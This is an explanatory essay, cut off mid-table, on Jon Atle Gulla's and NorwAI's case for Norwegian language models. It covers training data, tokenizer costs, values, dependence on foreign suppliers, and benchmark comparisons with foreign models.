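# Jon Atle Gulla's case for national Norwegian language models

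## Who is Jon Atle Gulla, and what is a Norwegian language model?

Jon Atle Gulla is a Norwegian computer scientist and a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. He directs the Norwegian Research Center for AI Innovation (NorwAI). He argues that Norway should build its own language models, based on Norwegian text and values, so that it does not depend on a few foreign technology companies. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022, runs on one. Gulla's centre built a small Norwegian test model that same year.

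### Career and research centre

Gulla's NTNU staff page, *Jon Atle Gulla*, lists a doctorate in computer science (1993), a master's degree in linguistics (1995) and a master's in management from London Business School (2003). He was an early manager at Fast Search & Transfer, a search-engine company that Microsoft bought for $1.3 billion in 2008, and he co-founded three other firms, including LingIT, which made spelling checkers.

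Before language models took over his field, much of Gulla's research concerned news recommendation, software that picks which articles to show each reader. He worked on it with Adresseavisen, the Trondheim newspaper, and in 2017 he and four colleagues published the Adressa dataset for testing such systems. He also co-founded a yearly workshop on the subject. From 2016 he wrote with others about detecting opinions in "under-resourced" languages, which have few texts and word lists for a computer to learn from. His later case rests on his ties to media houses and his concern with small languages, and he had both well before ChatGPT.

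NorwAI started on 1 October 2020 and is to run for eight years. It is a "centre for research-driven innovation", and its backers, as NTNU lists them, are the Research Council of Norway, three universities, two research institutes and 11 companies. By December 2025 the number of companies had grown to 12, as NorwAI (2025) reported. Retriever, a media-monitoring company and itself a founding partner, named the original members. Three of them matter most here:

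- Schibsted, a media group, chairs the consortium's board and supplies news articles for training.
- NRK, the public broadcaster, supplies news text and transcripts.
- DNB, a bank, sat with Schibsted on the steering committee for the centre's first large model and later joined its plans for finance models.

The chair is Sven Størmer Thaulow. In May 2023, when he was Schibsted's chief data and technology officer, he asked all Norwegian media companies to contribute text to a Norwegian model. Schibsted called the response overwhelmingly positive. Thaulow has since written with Gulla but also speaks for himself, and the two do not always make the same points. Some of the companies that back and govern the centre also supply its text and expect to use its models.

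Outside the centre, Gulla led the expert committee that wrote a practical guide to AI assistants in the workplace. Karianne Tung, the minister for digitalisation, who wants 80% of public bodies to adopt AI, received it on 16 June 2025. The guide contains a checklist, examples and a legal framework. It leaves out systems that make decisions on their own, and Gulla said in NorwAI's *AI Guide Ready for Use* (2025) that people with expertise in those "don't need a guide". The assistants that Norwegian state agencies use are mostly foreign products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Gulla is hardly against using them, but he objects to having no alternative.

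### How a language model is made

Gulla begins his explanation on NorwAI's website with the smartphone keyboard, which suggests the next word based on what the user has typed so far. Large language models work on the same principle.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes models with vocabularies of between 64,000 and 158,000 tokens. The choice of vocabulary matters for a small language because a vocabulary built mainly from English text breaks Norwegian words into many short fragments, so the model needs more steps to read or write the same sentence.

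The model uses the tokens so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and very large when *p* is close to zero. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the error a little smaller. NorwAI's models have between 369 million and 47 billion parameters.

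Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of text, and it is the most expensive stage. NorwAI's first collection, from 2023, held 25 billion tokens. About 20 billion came from text copied automatically from the web, 3.4 billion from the National Library and about 1 billion from Schibsted. The collection also included tweets and Reddit posts. The centre added Danish, Swedish and German text, and a little English, to make the models more robust on particular tasks. In 2024 it removed the social media posts and added more news from Schibsted, its newspaper VG, and NRK. By early 2025 the collection had reached 88 billion tokens, including nearly 6 billion from the media partners.

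Continual pretraining applies the same procedure to a model that somebody else has already pretrained. NorwAI takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it further on Norwegian text. Gulla and colleagues report that a model with 7.5 billion parameters took 5,100 processor-hours to train from scratch and 4,600 by continual pretraining. The saving is presumably small because the machines had to process the Norwegian text either way. The builder also gains what the foreign company's model had already learned, at that company's expense.

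A newly pretrained model continues texts but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples teaches it to do so. For this, NorwAI recruited 53 NTNU students, who spent three weeks writing nearly 5,000 questions and tasks with answers, while two more students checked the quality. About 3,600 examples concern Norwegian culture and almost 1,000 concern Norwegian words and expressions. Fine-tuning the 7.5-billion-parameter model on instructions took 38 processor-hours, under one per cent of the time used for its pretraining. NorwAI has also fitted models to particular tasks and fields with LoRA, a method that needs less computing because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The difference in computing needs between pretraining and fine-tuning largely explains why a university centre can fine-tune many models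 but pretrain only a few.

NorwAI has done least on alignment, the training that steers what a model says towards chosen values and away from harmful output. The centre did use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn a higher score, to improve summaries of news articles. The score measured how close in meaning the model's summary was to one that a person had written. That may teach a model to summarise well, but it has little to do with values, and Gulla and colleagues state that they have not specifically aligned any of their models against toxic or offensive text. In *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*, an April 2025 article, Gulla explained that the centre lacks the resources alignment requires.

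In *NorLLM*, a guide to its models that dates mostly from April 2024, NorwAI calls for models built on "Norwegian data and values". With so little alignment, any Norwegian values in its models have to come from the choice of text and from what 53 students wrote.

### Three meanings of "Norwegian model"

People use the phrase for three different products, and each leaves Norway with a different degree of independence.

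A model can be Norwegian because its makers trained it from scratch, mainly on Norwegian text. NorwAI's 2023 NorGPT models were trained this way, using only the centre's own text collection. So was NorLlama, which copies the design of Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, but uses none of Meta's parameters. A Norwegian builder that trains from scratch chooses all the training text, but is limited to what it can find.

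More often the phrase means a foreign open-weight model with continual pretraining on Norwegian. NorwAI's Magistral-24B (2025), for example, is built on a model from the French company Mistral. *Fra ord til økosystem* (2025), a survey by Agenda Kaupang and Simula Research Laboratory for the digitalisation ministry, found that Norwegian groups concentrate on adapting open foreign models because large general models require so much data, expertise and computing power. A foreign company cannot switch off a copy that runs on a computer in Trondheim, but the first and largest round of training took place abroad, on text that nobody in Norway selected. Norwegian groups can adapt the next version only if the company chooses to release it.

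Finally, the phrase can refer to a model fine-tuned for a single Norwegian field. In the summer of 2025, NorwAI fine-tuned several models for managing large construction projects. It also began a preliminary project with St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim and Hemit, which runs the computer systems of the region's hospitals, and planned finance models with DNB. The general model underneath may well be foreign, but the fine-tuned model is Norwegian because of its specialist material, such as the standards that apply to a building contract or the way doctors write in patient records.

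Gulla has meant different things by "Norwegian language model" at different times. In January 2023 he announced a large general model, which the centre then trained from scratch. Since 2025 he has mostly talked about specialised models. An argument for a model trained from scratch on Norwegian text does not automatically apply to a French model trained further on construction contracts.

### The languages and the other builders

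Norwegian has about five million speakers and two official written standards. Most people write Bokmål, which developed out of written Danish. A minority, mostly in the west, write Nynorsk, which a nineteenth-century linguist created from Norwegian dialects. The Sámi languages of the north belong to a different language family, so training a model on Norwegian text does little to improve its Sámi.

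Nearly all of what Gulla and colleagues count as the Norwegian portion of NorwAI's training text is Bokmål. Between the first collection and the third, Nynorsk rose from 1.1% to 5.2% of that portion, and Sámi from nothing to 0.155%. Åse Wetås, who directs the Language Council of Norway, told a meeting co-hosted by NorwAI in February 2024 that the country needs models that write good Norwegian in both standards and convey Norwegian values and attitudes (NorwAI, 2024). Judging by the training text, NorwAI's models still need to improve in Nynorsk and have barely started on Sámi. Agenda Kaupang and Simula Research Laboratory list the scarcity of Nynorsk and Sámi text among the obstacles to Norwegian models generally. Gulla has worked on part of the problem with Lars Bungum and Oscar Andreas Halvorsen, in a 2026 study of how well language models translate between Bokmål and Nynorsk.

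Two other institutions build Norwegian models on a comparable scale. The National Library of Norway supplies text to the other groups and also trains its own models. It launched the most recent of these, the Borealis family, in August 2026 under a government commission. The commission covers Bokmål, Nynorsk and the Sámi languages, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The Language Technology Group at the University of Oslo has trained Norwegian models since 2020. It is a partner in NorwAI but had not worked on the centre's own models as of *Large Language Models at University of Oslo* (Velldal, 2024).

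### Gulla's public statements

Gulla speaks often. NorwAI's *User-oriented dissemination*, a list of talks by the centre's staff, includes one from 2023 on what a state-run Norwegian language model might look like and one from 2025 with a title that means roughly "The great big AI world! What about little Norway?" Most of what he has published for general readers, though, appears on NorwAI's own website, partly in articles by Rolf Dyrnes Svendsen, the centre's communication manager, who has also written papers with him. It is the centre's account of its own work, and a reader should treat it as such. The main statements are these:

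- January 2023: Gulla announces a Norwegian model with 20 billion parameters and, in an article by NorwAI, presents national models as a way to preserve the country's digital independence.
- April 2024: NorwAI publishes the guide to its models. Its key messages are those of the institution. Gulla and Thaulow present the next set of models in Oslo on 15 May.
- April 2025: Writing under his own name, Gulla says that the centre never intended its models to replace the large international ones, and sets out plans for health, construction, finance and the ocean industries.
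- September 2025: In NorwAI's *A new NorLLM roadmap*, he says that the centre is gradually giving up the pretraining of general models in favour of fine-tuning specialised ones, although it is preparing one more general model.
- January 2026: With Peng Liu and Lemei Zhang, he publishes the technical report on all the centre's models.
- February 2026: Thaulow and Gulla, in *Norway Shouldn't Just Test AI Models*, argue that Norway should build specialised models as well as test foreign ones. The article first ran in the business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, and NorwAI posted its English translation on 26 February.

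## Why does Gulla say Norway should not rely on American models?

Gulla and others around NorwAI have given four reasons: foreign companies will neglect the Norwegian language, their models carry foreign values, a country that buys all its models comes to depend on the sellers, and Norwegian organisations should not have to send sensitive data abroad. Gulla made the points about language and dependence in January 2023. The point about values comes mostly from Thaulow and from NorwAI as an institution, although Gulla and Thaulow called for models suited to "our language, and our values" in a February 2026 article they both signed. The concern about sensitive data came largely from organisations that approached NorwAI.

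### Language

Gulla makes a commercial argument about language. As NorwAI paraphrases him, international technology companies are unlikely to give a small language as much attention as English. Teigland (2026), in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, makes much the same argument on behalf of the Language Council, saying that the Nordic countries are a fairly small market and that their interests do not always match those of the technology giants. But Teigland proposes Nordic models rather than purely Norwegian ones.

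If companies neglect a language, their training text would probably contain little of it. In May 2023 Thaulow told Norwegian media executives in Bergen that an estimated 0.36% of ChatGPT's text was Norwegian, according to NorwAI's *A national call for cooperation*. Aakre (2024), in *Big steps towards a Norwegian answer to ChatGPT*, an article about the University of Oslo's language group, put the share at 0.1%. OpenAI has not fully disclosed what it trained on, so both figures are guesses, and one is more than three times the other. Even a small share can be a lot of text, since 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token collection would be ten billion tokens, equal to two fifths of NorwAI's first collection.

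The effect on cost is easier to measure, because companies usually charge by the token. Before a company trains a model, it builds a vocabulary for the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) explains the usual method, which starts with single letters, finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large body of text, and joins them into a new entry, repeating this until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single entries, while rare words stay in fragments. Since most of the text is English, *meeting* is one token in OpenAI's GPT-6.1, while the Swedish *mötet* ("the meeting") is split into *mö* and *tet*.

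Silfverström, a co-founder of the company Klang, ran the same 3,000 sentences through twelve recent models and published the results in November 2026. Norwegian encyclopaedic text took more tokens than the same text in English, from 35% more with GPT-6.1 to 66% more with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The Norwegian translations were within 0.2% of the English originals in character count, so the models' vocabularies account for the whole difference. Users pay for the extra tokens and wait longer. Mistral Large 4 needed 40% more tokens for Norwegian, so choosing a European supplier does not in itself avoid the problem. Its vocabulary favours French letters over Scandinavian ones. Viking, an open model built for Nordic text, needed only about 5% more tokens for Swedish than for English.

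Nynorsk is slightly more expensive to process than Bokmål. Eliassen (2026), in *Dyrere å bruke KI på nynorsk enn bokmål*, reports that the company EcoDeco found several commercial models used 2.7% to 5.2% more tokens for Nynorsk. The National Library found a difference of about 6.5% per word with the tokenizer of Gemma 4, the Google model behind its Borealis 2 models, and about 2.6% with its own tokenizer. The choice of tokenizer mattered far more for North Sámi, for which Google's needed 2.46 tokens per word and the library's 1.35. Norwegian builders can therefore remove much of the extra cost by using their own tokenizer, but a group that adapts a foreign model keeps its tokenizer unless it changes the vocabulary. Gulla and colleagues added Norwegian entries to the vocabulary.

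A model can need extra tokens for Norwegian and still write it well. Javier de la Rosa, who heads the library's language model section, told Eliassen that the quality of the answers needs separate testing. The Language Council (Språkrådet) tested ChatGPT's writing in October 2024 and found two to three errors per 320-word page in Bokmål and about eight in Nynorsk (*Rapport fra test av sprakroboter 2025*). The test predates GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and current models may well make fewer mistakes. NorwAI called ChatGPT's Norwegian "not so impressive" even earlier, in January 2023. The complaint about bad Norwegian was probably always weak for Bokmål, but it was a serious one for Nynorsk in 2024, and a buyer should test a current model before dismissing it.

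Foreign companies could also make up for scarce Norwegian text by machine-translating English. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares models trained on native Norwegian text with models trained on translations. The native-text models did better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from NRK. The translation-trained models did better, late in training, on Norwegian versions of two standard tests of common sense and science knowledge. Translated text can apparently teach a model a good deal about the world, but less about what Norwegians know and how they phrase things. This is good evidence for collecting Norwegian text, but weaker evidence for having a Norwegian developer build the model, since a foreign company can train on the same text if it can get it.

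### Values

NorwAI asks for models built on Norwegian values, but its guide does not define those values. Thaulow came closer to an explanation in Bergen, where he said that children use ChatGPT for schoolwork, almost as a personalised textbook, and that Norwegian society has always controlled the textbooks its children use. He also quoted Jill Walker Rettberg, a researcher at the University of Bergen, who described ChatGPT as "multilingual, but monocultural". Rettberg meant that ChatGPT answers in Norwegian but learned mostly from English text, and that a fairly small group of contractors in the United States then shaped its values by rating answers. Schibsted also said that models inherit values from the text they learn from and from the people who train and align them.

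Rettberg also thought that OpenAI might learn Norwegian users' preferences from their feedback, in which case Norway would perhaps not need its own AI to get Norwegian values. Thaulow's comparison with textbooks has a weakness too, because a teacher can read a textbook before choosing it, but nobody can read everything a model might answer. That is a good reason to worry about models in schools, including Norwegian ones.

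Andrey Kutuzov, a researcher at the University of Oslo, gave Aakre an example of what Norwegian values could mean in a language model. He said American models present the division of jobs between men and women as more stereotypical than it really is in Norway. This claim could be checked, but the article contains no measurement.

Researchers have since worked out ways to measure such differences. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses two large opinion surveys that together cover adults in 92 countries. For each question, on topics such as family, work, religion and the environment, it calculates the weighted share of a population that takes the affirmative side. It represents a country's values as a list of these shares, which can be compared with a model's answers. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares six models' answers to a questionnaire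 on moral intuitions with those of a Norwegian sample. It also uses prompts that tell a model to answer as a typical Norwegian. One of these prompts describes a person who gives somewhat more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity.

This approach defines Norwegian values as the average of Norwegians' answers. That makes them measurable, but an average hides disagreement, and a Norwegian who disagrees with the majority about religion is no less Norwegian. Somebody has to decide whose answers a national model should resemble. The same problem arises in Denmark, where *SDUs DAISY* (2026) presents a test of models' knowledge of Danish culture and acknowledges that who gets to define that culture is an open question. Prompting may also be a cheaper way to make a model reflect Norwegian values. If a paragraph of instructions brings a foreign model close enough to Norwegian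 opinion, a school has little need for a separate model for this purpose.

NorwAI's practice falls well short of its demand. It tries to teach models about Norway by example mainly through instructions that NTNU students wrote. Gulla and colleagues used a questionnaire to pick students who knew Norwegian expressions and local culture. Of the nearly 5,000 tasks, 4,623 are questions with a written answer. One example is a question about which feelings do not go with having butterflies in the stomach (sorrow and anger), and another is about "Ti på topp", a hiking scheme run by a company sports association. None of the four examples in their technical report calls for a moral or political judgement. A model can learn a great deal about Norway from such material and still have no particularly Norwegian values.

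NorwAI's own *Requirements for Large Language Models*, from April 2024, set a higher standard. It describes alignment as having a large group of people rank a model's answers, which requires "a representative sample of people". The students, all from one university, were not a representative sample of Norwegians, and they wrote examples rather than ranking answers. A year later Gulla wrote that the centre, short of resources, would address alignment only "to a limited extent". The centre has Norwegian test sets for bias and toxicity, but they are machine translations, and Gulla and colleagues report no results from them.

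Thaulow explained in Bergen that a raw model reproduces the prejudices in its source text and can write bomb recipes and Nazi manifestos, so somebody has to align it, preferably in a Norwegian setting. Until that happens, an American model with somewhat American values may well be safer for a classroom than an unaligned Norwegian one.

### Dependence

In January 2023 Gulla spoke of keeping Norway's "digital independence" and escaping a monopoly of international companies. Relying on these companies carries several risks, and a national model protects against some better than others.

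The most dramatic risk is loss of access. According to *Norway must ensure digital sovereignty*, by the engineers' union NITO, US authorities cut off all foreigners' access to the American company Anthropic's strongest tools overnight, for reasons of national security. NITO considers this proof that the risk is no longer theoretical. Together with Tekna and the Consumer Council, it wants public bodies to demand open interfaces and documented ways of leaving a supplier when they make purchases. Being able to switch helps if one company fails or raises its prices, but it helps less if the US government restricts all American suppliers at once. Norway would then need a model already on its own machines or a supplier from another country.

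Rising prices are a slower risk. In Digi.no's *Ekstraregning for KI like rundt hjørnet* (2026), the IT adviser Henrik Zangenberg argues that American companies keep their prices artificially low to win customers. If so, organisations that have built their services around these models will pay more later, and Norwegian users will pay the increase on at least a third more tokens. Competition between suppliers and the option of running an open-weight model limit how much any one supplier can raise its prices.

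Another reason is foreign control. Thaulow wanted models that Norwegians could use without American control, and warned that the technology would not necessarily be "democratized". A company that runs a closed model can change how the model answers, withdraw a version or alter the terms of use, and its Norwegian customers have little say.

Gulla's more recent concern is loss of expertise. Thaulow and Gulla argue that Norway invests heavily in using AI and far less in the skills needed to understand, adapt and evaluate it. Norway had few people with these skills to begin with. In 2024 NorwAI counted only three Norwegian institutions that worked with very large language models: NTNU, the University of Oslo and the National Library. About 200 NTNU students a year wrote master's theses on AI, but relatively few worked directly with language models.

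An obvious objection is that NorwAI's own models depend on foreign companies. Since 2023 the centre has trained only one model from scratch, a version of its 7.5-billion-parameter model from 2024, and that one uses Mistral's design. It made the others, including the largest and the newest, by further training models from Mistral or Meta. Gulla and his colleagues trained every model on chips from Nvidia, and most of the later ones with software from MosaicML, both American companies.

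The National Library is in the same position. The state pays 45 million kroner a year so that the library can train on newspaper text, but the library's Borealis models start from Google's Gemma. Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, welcomes the models but points out that the sovereignty they offer still depends on an American base model. Wilfred Østgulen, the library's IT director, said at the launch that Norway had to work this way to have a chance.

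How much this weakens Gulla's argument depends on the risk. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy, so an adapted foreign model protects against sudden loss of access about as well as one trained from scratch. It also replaces per-token fees with the cost of machines, electricity and staff. It gives Norway only partial control. Nygård-Hansen says Borealis gives Norway more say over the Norwegian training data, the adaptation and where the models run, but Google made the earlier choices. People who adapt a model gain much of the expertise they would gain by building one, though they get less practice in making the earliest decisions.

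Training from scratch would still require foreign chips, and computing power would again be a problem. Thaulow said in 2023 that the 23-billion-parameter model had occupied NTNU's Idun cluster for three months. For a model about twice that size, NorwAI had booked half of Norway's annual capacity on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. LUMI is available for research, but NorwAI notes that nobody can use it to run a model for regular users. Gulla's word "independence" is too strong for what the centre has achieved. Norway can have a fallback and people who know how to use it, and an adapted foreign model provides most of that.

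### Sensitive data

By April 2024 several public organisations and companies had asked the centre for an alternative to the international models. According to NorwAI's *The demand for Norwegian Models*, they were mainly concerned about the handling of sensitive and copyrighted data and the poor quality of the Norwegian. Some wanted a secure general model as part of a national infrastructure, while others wanted to adapt a model themselves and run it locally without sharing their data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up passages in an organisation's own documents before it answers, and those documents are often sensitive. Karl Aksel Festø, an engineering manager at DNB, said that the bank needs to be able to fine-tune models and host them in Norway to handle sensitive data.

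Typing a patient's history into ChatGPT sends it to another company's computers, while a model running on the hospital's own machines keeps it there. Erik Velldal, a professor at the University of Oslo, made this point about health data to Aakre. But Velldal called for an open model that developers can run themselves, and many foreign models meet that requirement.

Gulla's own university offers a good example. Staff and students at NTNU can use a chat service called GPT NTNU, which the university developed with the University of Oslo. In the summer of 2026 NTNU listed six models and the classes of data for which it had approved each of them:

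| Model | Developer | Where it runs | Approved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI (US) | NTNU | Open, internal, confidential* |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (China) | NTNU | Open, internal, confidential* |
| NorwAI Magistral | NorwAI (Norway) | NTNU, still in testing | Open, internal |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | NTNU | Open, internal |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral AI (France) | NTNU | Open, internal |
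| GPT-5.1 Thinking | OpenAI (US) | Microsoft's Azure cloud | Open, internal |

*Only without personal data. Examples are trade secrets and information subject to export control.

NTNU allows an American and a Chinese model to process trade secrets, but not the model that its own researchers made. NorwAI's model is still in testing, and Kimi and Mistral also run on NTNU's machines without that approval, so this does not prove that NorwAI's model is less secure. But country of origin clearly does not determine which models are approved. The service has no general approval for personal data with any model. Researchers who want to process such data need a legal basis and must assess the risks, so a hospital cannot avoid that work by choosing a Norwegian model.

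There are also practical obstacles. Gulla and colleagues offer the centre's models to Nordic organisations for research and experimental use, which differs from daily use in a hospital. Magistral needs roughly 64 to 80 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has, so several smaller companies and public agencies asked the centre to host the models for them. Gulla replied in April 2025 that NorwAI had neither the mandate nor the resources to do so permanently, though it would look into a trial period. The centre has since worked with the telecommunications company Telenor on running the models at scale. Another option is a smaller model, such as the four-billion-parameter Borealis model that Nygård-Hansen runs on a laptop.

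Sensitive data is a strong argument for running models in Norway, but not for building them there. Gulla gives a better reason to build models for hospitals in Norway. He wrote in 2025 that experiments in the health sector had shown that international models did not understand the professional terminology well enough. If that is still true, running a foreign model on a hospital's own computer will keep patient records private, but the model will still misread some of them.

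## Can Norwegian models compete with much larger foreign ones?

Organisations that tried NorwAI's models after the launch in May 2024 were mostly positive, but several told the centre that the models generally could not replace the large international ones. Gulla reported this himself in the April 2025 article, where he said that replacing them was never the intention. Named critics who make this objection against NorwAI are hard to find in the Norwegian press, but other Norwegian model builders accept its premise. In 2024 Andrey Kutuzov admitted to Aakre that the University of Oslo's models were still far from offering what the commercial ones do. His colleague Erik Velldal explained that a model becomes poor if it learns from too little text for its size.

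Gulla's reply does not fit well with what others around the centre had said earlier. In 2023, Thaulow appealed to media companies for a Norwegian model that "would compete with foreign ones", according to NorwAI's *We need a Norwegian language model*. The next step was to be a model with 50 billion parameters. NorwAI's *Four models built*, from the following winter, describes the goal as a comprehensive general-purpose model with about 40 billion parameters by the end of 2024. These were not Gulla's own words, but in November 2024 he told NorwAI that the centre had proven it could build "competitive" models. A model can be competitive at some Norwegian tasks without being a substitute for ChatGPT, so the results have to be examined task by task.

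### Too little text for a large model

Much of the growth in NorwAI's text collection since 2023 came from the National Library, whose contribution had reached 21.9 billion tokens by early 2025, but text from the web still makes up more than half. Gulla and colleagues give these figures for the main models:

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Text collection (billions of tokens) | Starting point | Processor-hours |
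|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorGPT-369M | 2023 | 0.37 | 25 | From scratch | 1,300 (A100) |
| NorGPT-3B | 2023 | 2.95 | 25 | From scratch | 2,600 (A100) |
| NorGPT-23B | 2023 | 23.0 | 25 | From scratch | 53,100 (A100) |
| NorwAI-Mistral-7B | 2024 | 7.5 | 51 | Mistral model | 4,600 (H100) |
| NorwAI-Mixtral-8x7B | 2024 | 47.0 | 51 | Mistral model | 31,100 (H100) |
| NorwAI-Magistral-24B | 2025 | 23.9 | 88 | Mistral model | 22,000 (H100) |

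The H100 is a newer, faster chip than the A100, so an hour in the last three rows represents more computing than an hour in the first three.

NorGPT-23B was the centre's most ambitious attempt to train a model from scratch, but it was trained on far too little text. The usual rule of thumb for how much text a model needs comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, known as "Chinchilla" after the model they trained. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A builder with a fixed computing budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and amount of text should grow in about the same proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter.

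NorwAI had 25 billion tokens for a model with 23 billion parameters, or about 1.1 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model that size needs 460 billion tokens, about 18 times what NorwAI had. By the same rule, 25 billion tokens are enough for a model with about 1.25 billion parameters.

Developers can get more out of a small text collection by training on it several times. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which four passes over the same text worked about as well as new text. But four passes would have brought NorGPT-23B to only a little over four tokens per parameter. The tokens-per-parameter rule describes the best use of a computing budget, not a minimum, so a model that falls short of it can still work, but it will be bigger and more expensive than its text justifies.

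The test results roughly match the rule's prediction. Samuel and colleagues write that NorGPT-23B did not outperform models with 3 billion parameters. This is slightly too harsh, since Gulla and colleagues report that it was three to five percentage points more accurate than NorGPT-3B on three tests of language understanding. In conversation, however, the smaller model did better on several measures and the larger one on only one. NorGPT-23B had used 20 times as many processor-hours. *NLEBench+NorGLM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Gulla co-wrote, attributes the larger model's lack of advantage to the shortage of text.

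More Norwegian text would help, but there is not enough of it. Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo found about 24 billion words of Norwegian in good public collections, roughly a thousandth of what is available in English. They calculate that this is enough for a model with one billion parameters. To train NorMistral-11B, which has 11.4 billion, they started from a Mistral model already trained on a large, mostly English collection. They then repeated the Norwegian text and added Swedish, Danish, Icelandic, Faroese, English and computer code, which gave them 250 billion tokens, or about 22 per parameter.

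NorwAI turned to continual pretraining for most of its models in the winter of 2023–24. Its 47-billion-parameter model was larger than planned, but only because Mistral had done the first round of training. That model is also a "mixture of experts" that uses two of its eight sets of expert parameters for each token, so it takes less computing to run than an ordinary model of the same size.

### Results on Norwegian tests

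The best independent evidence on NorwAI's models comes from NorEval, a set of tests developed by researchers at the University of Oslo and the National Library. The *NorEval dashboard*, from the university's Language Technology Group (LTG), explains the method. The tests use material written in Norwegian rather than machine translations from English, and cover both Bokmål and Nynorsk. Most tasks come with four to six differently worded prompts, because a model's score can depend on the wording. The dashboard rescales the scores so that 0 is the score from guessing and 100 is perfect.

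Gulla and colleagues reproduce the NorEval results for eight models with about seven billion parameters. NorwAI-Mistral-7B has the highest average, 45.5. The most informative comparison is with Mistral-7B, the French original without Norwegian training:

| Skill | NorwAI-Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| Norwegian language knowledge | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| Machine translation | 73.2 | 57.5 |
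| Commonsense reasoning | 35.9 | 21.1 |
| Summarisation | 31.9 | 29.5 |
| Norwegian-specific and world knowledge | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Sentiment analysis | 70.7 | 77.7 |
| Truthfulness | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.1 | 47.1 |
| **Average** | **45.5** | **39.7** |

Continual pretraining doubled the score for knowledge of the language, but the model got worse at four of the nine skills. Gulla and colleagues describe NorwAI-Mistral-7B as the best of the eight models in most categories. It has the best average but comes first in only two categories, commonsense reasoning and translation.

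It is odd that a model should score lower on knowledge of Norway and the world after training on billions of words of Norwegian. This is probably because the category combines two very different tests, one of quiz questions from NRK, many of them about Norway, and one of science questions adapted from an English test. Samuel and colleagues report the two separately, although they compare NorwAI's model with Mistral-Nemo-12B, a larger and newer Mistral model. NorwAI's model answered 55.2% of the quiz questions in Bokmål correctly, against 47.4% for Mistral-Nemo, but only 52.3% of the science questions, against 86.9%. Norwegian training seems to teach a model about Norway but do little for its general knowledge, and may even overwrite some of it.

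NorwAI's model won ten of the 17 tests in that comparison, and Mistral-Nemo won seven. NorwAI's model did better at grammar correction, translation into Norwegian and telling the Scandinavian languages apart. Mistral-Nemo was much better at understanding and summarising texts. In one reading test with four answer options, where guessing gives 25%, NorwAI's model scored 33.4% and Mistral-Nemo 62.8%. So for asking questions about a long Norwegian document, an unmodified foreign model was already the better choice in early 2025.

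NorEval also supports the decision to stop training models from scratch. The Oslo group had built two models of the same size, one from scratch and one from Mistral-7B. The model trained from scratch averaged 38.5, slightly below the original Mistral-7B, while the one built from Mistral-7B averaged 43.6. NorEval's developers build models that compete with NorwAI's, which if anything makes the centre's first place more credible. But NorwAI came first among small models, none of which had the size or training of the commercial ones.

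Only one test directly compared a NorwAI model with a leading commercial model on a newspaper's own task. Schibsted took 51 news articles and collected three summaries of each, one by a journalist, one by OpenAI's GPT-4 and one by the version of NorwAI-Mixtral-8x7B fine-tuned on instructions. Evaluators rated every summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. According to Gulla and colleagues, NorwAI's model had a higher average rating than both GPT-4 and the journalists.

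This result is encouraging, but it comes from a small sample of 51 articles, and Gulla and colleagues call it preliminary. Because the rating was blind, Schibsted's evaluators could not knowingly favour the model, which comes from a centre whose board Schibsted chairs. But the model still had the advantage of having learned from Schibsted's own journalism. Gulla and colleagues mention informativeness, coherence and readability as criteria, but not accuracy, which a newspaper would presumably care about most. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how the Norwegian model would compare with those a newspaper could buy now.

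### What newspapers and books add

Norway might have better text than foreign companies, even if it cannot match them in quantity. The National Library receives a copy of everything published in the country. It has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers, and much of this text cannot be copied from the open web. Most of it is under copyright, and in late 2023 the publishers' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers were to train models on it. The culture ministry wanted to know how much the material would improve a model, so the library, the University of Oslo and NorwAI set up an experiment called Mímir to find out.

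*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), which Gulla co-authored, describes the design. The researchers assembled a "base" collection of 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers, and an "extended" collection of 82 billion words that included them. They trained two models on each collection, one from scratch and one starting from Mistral-7B. All four had seven billion parameters and processed the same number of tokens, about 256 billion.

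To separate the effects of different kinds of text, the researchers took the from-scratch base model and trained it further on nine selections, such as only newspapers or only fiction. With four more models fine-tuned on instructions, this made 17 models and 270,000 processor-hours. They then tested the models on 28 tasks. The average changes from the base model were:

| Added text | Change in average performance |
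|---|---|
| All the publishers' text (extended model) | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
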